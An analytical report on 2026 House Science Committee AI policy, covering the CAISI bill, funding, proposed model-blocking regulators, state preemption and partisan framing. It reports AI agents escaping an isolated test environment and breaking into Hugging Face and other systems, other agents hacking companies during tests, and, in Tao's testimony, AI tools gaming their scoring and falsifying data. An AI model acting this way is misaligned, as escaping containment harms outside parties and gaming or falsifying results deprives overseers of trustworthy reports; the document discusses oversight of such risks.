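Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026. Its original cosponsors included Babin and Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and the text that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared for the markup would require the center to be established within 60 days of enactment.

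The center's evaluations would stay voluntary and confidential. The bill would also protect information that companies share from public disclosure and regulatory use, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. Companies would probably share more on those terms. But if the center found something alarming, the public might not hear of it, and regulators could have trouble acting on it.

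The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, so the bill would allow roughly double the current budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, about what Farshchi said it cost to train a single leading model in 2023. Testing costs much less than training, but even the larger budget would be small compared with the budgets of the companies the center works with.

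His other amendment would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The center would need both changes to grow much, because it would need permission to hire more experts and money to pay them. Obernolte withdrew both amendments. He said that the right numbers were not yet clear and that members would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor, Roll Call reported.

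In his opening statement, which the House Science Committee published, Babin said funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the authorization to "undermine future progress on the bill." The sponsor and the chair therefore both thought $20 million was too low but left it in place. They may have feared that a larger sum would reduce support for the bill on the floor.

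The committee's June 25 vote is the latest action on the bill listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Because the Congress ends on January 3, the provisions for the center probably have the best chance of passing as part of a larger bill.

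### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, Delangue's company. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw and also got into accounts on other platforms before anyone stopped them, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also hacked into other companies' systems during tests.

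This case is hard for a voluntary center to address because the harm happened during OpenAI's own testing. CAISI's agreements mainly cover evaluating models before public release, and by that stage a company may have been running a dangerous model internally for some time. CAISI could have written good guidance on isolating test environments, but it could not have required OpenAI to follow that guidance or inspected the environment without permission.

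A regulator that could only block public releases would not have stopped the attack, because it took place during an internal test. Preventing such an attack would take rules on how companies contain and monitor models during development, and someone with the authority to check that companies follow them.

Congress responded mostly with letters and briefings. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10 and called for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The Next Web counted no hearings, subpoenas or rules in the congressional response that month.

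The "AI Agent Cyber Incident" in the title of Babin's September 15 statement was probably the July break-in. Targeted News Service carried the release, which his office filed under subjects including global competitiveness and oversight. The committee's December 1 hearing on AI was about the technology's benefits.

On October 28, the Democratic committee leaders made a more specific request, for incident reports within 48 hours. They wrote that Congress "must have the best information available" to fill gaps in AI governance, according to House Science Committee Democrats. Murdick had recommended incident reporting three years earlier. But a company could keep an embarrassing incident quiet, including under the committee's June flaw-tracking bill, which the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarizes.

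### Whether the government should be able to block models

Three proposals pending in December 2026 would go beyond a voluntary center. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with H.R. 9363. Its descriptions of the three proposals come from Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could do |
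|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Obernolte | The center, with the developer's agreement | Evaluate models and promote voluntary standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before release |
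| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The best argument for a voluntary center is that companies have most of the relevant information. They have the unreleased models and the staff who understand them, and they will probably be more candid with a tester that cannot punish them. Critics reply that cooperation is least reliable when a company has something to hide. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

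Supporters of a voluntary approach can also point to Lofgren's worry that Congress might write bad licensing rules for a technology it does not understand. That worry has lost some force since 2023, because the government has now tested several generations of models. When Lucas asked about regulating particular uses of AI, Matheny replied that nobody could list every dangerous use of a general-purpose model in advance, so testing the model itself mattered. But tests can miss dangers, and a regulator would still have to decide which results were bad enough to justify blocking a model.

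The main argument for a regulator is that a bad test result would have consequences. At present a developer can read CAISI's findings and release the model anyway. The main objection is that an agency with a budget of about $10 million could not examine every important model thoroughly, so approvals would be either slow or superficial. The FRONTIER and MONITOR proposals would have outside organizations do the testing, and those organizations would need some protection from pressure by the companies they examine. The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators, and CAISI would need many more of them than it could hire under H.R. 9363.

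Blocking a release also doesn't stop the company from using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, by requiring tests before both internal and public deployment. It would also let CAISI require human oversight and limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues thought this could let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The act is the best suited of the three proposals to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But most of its provisions, other than emergency orders to halt a model, would not take effect for 18 months, and AI may have changed a great deal by then.

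With these powers, company engineers who now discuss a model's weaknesses with CAISI in confidence would be talking to an agency that could stop the model's release. One possible solution is to separate voluntary research from enforcement, with different staff and rules on what they can share, but the two groups would need many of the same experts.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. In 2023, Lofgren, who is seeking the committee's chair, leaned toward registration over licensing. The MONITOR and SAFE proposals both go well beyond registration.

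## How the two parties frame AI

Since 2018, Democrats and Republicans on the committee have agreed that the government should fund AI research and that the United States should lead the field. Democrats have usually argued that leadership also requires protection from harm and, since 2025, protection of the science agencies from White House cuts. Republicans have usually argued that it requires lighter regulation and, more recently, a single set of national rules.

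### Opening statements from 2018 to 2026

Eddie Bernice Johnson gave an opening statement on AI when Democrats were in the minority and another a year later, when they held the majority. In the first, *Opening Statement*, Johnson (2018) called world leadership "open for the taking" and spoke mostly about research funding and training, mentioning algorithmic bias only briefly. Her fellow Democrat Lipinski (2018), in *Opening Statement*, gave more time to jobs but also warned that biased data would produce biased results from seemingly objective machines.

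As chair, Johnson devoted a June 2019 hearing to AI's societal and ethical implications. In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing*, Johnson (2019) cited gender discrimination in job ads and racial discrimination in predictive policing. She faulted President Trump's executive order and research plan for treating ethics as "an add-on," and said that leading would take a willingness to invest.

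Jim Baird, who spoke for the Republicans, was glad that the administration had made AI research a priority. But he also said that thoroughly examining bias, ethics and reliability was critical to American leadership, according to the statement posted by House Science Committee Republicans. He feared that countries "who don't share our values" would set the standards. Johnson feared that the United States would lose the same influence if it neglected ethics.

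None of these four statements named China. At the January 14, 2026, hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan, both Republican chairs warned about the Chinese Communist Party. Zoe Lofgren brought up China to attack the administration for buying stakes in private companies, including nearly 10 percent of Intel. She called this socialism and asked how it differed from Chinese state capitalism, according to Lima-Strong's transcript for Tech Policy Press (2026).

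The parties also no longer meant the same thing by "bias." Brian Babin asked Michael Kratsios, the hearing's only witness, about the plan's proposal to remove "bias and discrimination" from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Kratsios replied that political rhetoric corrupted NIST's scientific work. Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, read out posts in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler. She asked whether the government should reward xAI with contracts. Kratsios said he was not familiar with those purchases and that federal employees who misused AI tools should be held accountable.

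A change of majority affects the committee's hearings more than its bills. Under Frank Lucas, the main 2023 hearing was about "advancing innovation," but the committee kept working on documentation and standards. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, from September 2024, Lucas compared a bipartisan bill on documenting AI systems to nutrition labels. Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, made the same comparison in January 2026 for the READ AI Models Act, her bill with Jay Obernolte. The tone of the hearings may depend more on which party holds the White House than on which chairs the committee. In both 2019 and 2026, Democrats directed their sharpest criticism at the Trump administration rather than at the committee's Republicans.

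### Does competition with China call for speed?

The case for speed depends on the assumptions that China is close behind, that rules slow American companies down, and that losing the lead would do more damage than moving too fast.

There is good evidence that China is close to the United States in AI. At the April 2025 hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, Stevens (2025) said its R1 model was on par with some of the most advanced American systems. People had called its release a "sputnik moment," though she cautioned against reading too much into it. In January 2026 Kratsios said that the United States had a comfortable lead in 2020, but that it had begun to shrink significantly by 2024. He also said the country still had a "very obvious lead" in chips, models and applications. These statements are consistent, but the size of the remaining lead matters because a larger one gives the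 country more room to be cautious.

The Sputnik comparison does not clearly support deregulation, either. Congress responded to the Soviet satellite mainly by spending on science and education and by creating NASA. The House created the Science Committee the year after the launch.

Kratsios's answers only partly supported the idea that rules are the main obstacle. When David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked whether the lack of federal preemption was the main hurdle to innovation, Kratsios said it was "certainly up there." But when Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked what was limiting the physical build-out of AI, Kratsios named electric power. He told another Republican that most of the remaining permitting bottlenecks were state and local. Loosening rules on how AI models behave would not help with power, though faster permits would.

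George Whitesides, a California Democrat, questioned whether falling behind was the greater danger. He asked how the administration was planning for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Kratsios supported federal research on the problem but thought that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. "We'll see," Whitesides replied, and said that the future of the human race was at stake. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in made harm from AI agents acting outside their limits much harder to call hypothetical, though it did not involve recursive self-improvement.

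The parties partly reversed their usual positions on chip exports. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, welcomed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China because they would keep American chips the world standard. Kratsios said the rules capped those exports at half the volume sold to US customers, barred Chinese companies from using the chips in data centers abroad, and kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

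Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asked whether H200 chips could help design nuclear weapons or nerve agents. Kratsios answered that China already had chips that could do such work. Foster said that more chips would still help, and asked how the government would know what foreign buyers were doing with them. Kratsios said the government could see who the end users were when they applied for export licenses. Foster's objection stands, because knowing who the buyers are does not reveal what they run on the chips. In this exchange, China was the Democrat's reason for wanting tighter controls and the Republican's reason for wanting more trade.

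### Who should regulate, Congress or the states?

Obernolte opened the January questioning with preemption. He said the federal government should first define which AI rules belong to interstate commerce, and states could then experiment with the rest. Nobody, he said, wanted to shut the states out. Kratsios argued that fifty sets of rules favored "deep-pocketed" technology companies over start-ups, which could not afford to comply with them all.

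That concern is reasonable for laws that apply to small companies, but weaker for the state laws on frontier models, whose main duties apply to the largest developers.

Members also argued about an executive order Trump signed in December 2025. Lofgren said the order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold billions in broadband funding. The order also asked Kratsios and David Sacks, a White House adviser, to work on national legislation. Kratsios said the legislation should leave in place lawful state measures on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

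Lofgren thought the order unconstitutional. She did not defend every state AI law, and said California's governor, with support from the state's members of Congress, had vetoed one bill because it went too far. She objected to stopping the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing." She also cited Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and a letter from 36 state attorneys general of both parties opposing hasty preemption.

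Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, noted that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. He asked what part of the Constitution let the OSTP director overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that the decision belonged to the commerce secretary, who would consult him. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, called the moratorium a handout to "billionaire tech bros."

Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, asked how Washington could work with states like his, which has an AI office and a regulatory sandbox where companies can test products under relaxed rules. The answer, which the transcript credits to Obernolte but which reads like Kratsios's, was that more states should do this. Sandboxes also differ from state to state, so the administration seems to object less to variety than to what some states require.

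The two parties were closer on the eventual goal. Beyer said he did not want a "Tower of Babel" once a meaningful national framework existed, and offered to work with Kratsios on one. The parties disagreed mostly about whether states should have to wait for that framework.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a trade on June 4, 2026, in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would not have affected laws on how people use or deploy AI.

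In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would probably have left in place two of the state laws Beyer cited in January, Colorado's effort to stop discrimination in hiring and New York's requirement that chatbots identify themselves, because they mostly concern use. It would have preempted California's transparency rules for models, which he also cited. Trahan's office said that the draft would preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys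 general could still have enforced the federal versions.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding the states. The three-year limit only partly addresses these objections. It would have made Congress revisit the question, but AI can change a lot in three years, and a state that found a new danger in how companies build models could not have acted on it in that time.

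In July, the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, so it no longer includes that part of the trade.

### Do the cuts undermine the AI plan?

Democrats' other main argument in January was that the administration was weakening the agencies its plan depended on. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reported that Haley Stevens cited a proposed $325 million cut to NIST that would eliminate about 500 jobs. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said NIST had fired more than 400 people and NSF had lost over a third of its staff. He asked how these staff losses fit with the Tech Force, a new program to bring technologists into government.

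Kratsios called them "separate issues." He said that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest in the Tech Force and that any organization should have the team best suited to its goals. Asked specifically about NIST, he said he was not familiar with the firings. He also told Babin that AI was the only area where the administration had kept its proposed research funding steady.

That defense covers AI research grants, but not necessarily the people who work out how to measure AI systems. Yet Kratsios himself wanted NIST to develop the science of testing AI. He thought the government paid too much attention to a handful of frontier models, and he wanted NIST to focus especially on the smaller, specialized models that hospitals, banks and farms will use. To test those, NIST would need experts in many fields besides AI.

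The Democrats' case also had a gap, because no member said how many of the lost employees had worked on AI. Their best example came from Valerie Foushee, whose North Carolina district includes Durham. She described a $285 million institute there that used AI to improve chip manufacturing and had attracted more than 120 partners. The administration had canceled it a month earlier, although the AI Action Plan called for bringing AI into chip manufacturing. Kratsios said he did not know the details and would ask the Commerce Department.

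Suzanne Bonamici applied the same argument to education. The plan relied on the Education Department to promote AI skills while the administration was trying to close the department. She said the country could not lead by "building faster and training slower." Kratsios cited a White House task force on AI education and about $100 million in Labor Department training awards. These address part of her concern, but she doubted that free materials from companies could replace the teacher training the administration was cutting.

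### "Pro-innovation" and "pro-regulation"

The labels "pro-innovation" for Republicans and "pro-regulation" for Democrats partly fit the January hearing but fit the committee's legislation less well. Obernolte, a Republican chair, backed fines of $1 million a day, and in June 2026 both parties approved ten AI bills with almost no dissent.

The main fight at that markup was over what the bill on data centers' energy and water use should measure. Rivas wanted it to cover the effects on surrounding communities too, but said "the majority threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment." She did not know whether the threat came from Babin or his staff, and she never offered the amendment. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate," but that nobody should assume the committee would consider or adopt an amendment just because it was offered, Roll Call reported.

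His reply did not address her complaint that she had been kept from offering the amendment at all. Her amendment also would not have regulated anyone. Republicans may have worried that data on local harms would help opponents of data centers, or that the change would lose votes for the bill, but Babin gave neither reason. Lofgren said afterward, in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), that Republicans had also blocked or defeated proposals on young people's exposure to AI and on community colleges. She was still proud of the ten bills and hoped the president would sign them.

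The hearing of December 1, 2026 fits the labels even less well. Republicans titled it "Innovation at Work." The headline on Lofgren's opening statement, carried by Targeted News Service, described it more neutrally as a hearing on AI's impact on the scientific enterprise.

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, testified that AI's effect on mathematics was "nothing short of a new Industrial Revolution" (*Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, 2026). He said AI agents had solved long-standing problems, often with little expertise from the people running them. But he also said that AI was now producing answers faster than anyone could understand them, and that students were using it for their assignments without developing their own intuition.

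Tao's case for oversight began with why AI does so well in mathematics, where people can quickly and reliably check an answer. In work that is harder to check, AI tools had gamed their scoring, stretched models beyond their safe range and even falsified data. Human scientists do such things too, he said, but safeguards designed for human error and fraud may be "grossly inadequate" against a frontier model. He asked for:

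- "strenuous testing and regulation" of new models and capabilities, drawing on the federal science laboratories
- more federal support for basic research, in AI and in the sciences that use it
- many more people trained to explain, audit and control AI systems
- independent scientific advice for Congress, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and defunded it in 1995, after it had produced about 750 assessments and other documents, according to Radar Digital's *Terence Tao calls for stricter AI regulation in the US* (2026). Reviving the office would partly address Lofgren's 2023 worry that Congress did not know enough to write licensing rules. It would not settle what the rules should be, and lawmakers could ignore the office's advice.

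The hearing page from House Science Committee Republicans lists Tao last and doesn't show which party invited him. His call for regulation was an ordinary minority response to the majority's theme if Democrats invited him, but more surprising if Republicans did. Either way, he saw regulation as part of getting the benefits the hearing was meant to celebrate.

### What Democrats plan for 2027

Two weeks before the November election, committee Democrats hoped to reverse the damage they said Trump had done to science while pursuing bipartisan priorities, Daniel (2026) reports in *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress' House Science Committee*. After the election, Lofgren again made science her first priority, with AI on her legislative agenda. Her plans for January also included the Environmental Protection Agency and climate science, Curwood and Doering (2026) report in *A New Top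 Priority for House Democrats?*.

AI will therefore compete with a large backlog of other oversight. The most likely early items are those Democrats could not get through in 2026, such as the effects of data centers and young people's exposure to AI. Lofgren also told Kratsios in January that she was starting an investigation into Grok-generated sexualized images of children, and she invited Republicans to join.

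Binding rules for frontier models would be harder to enact because Trump will still be president and could veto them. He may ask for preemption of state AI laws in return for signing, and Democrats would then have to decide how much state authority to give up for federal rules.
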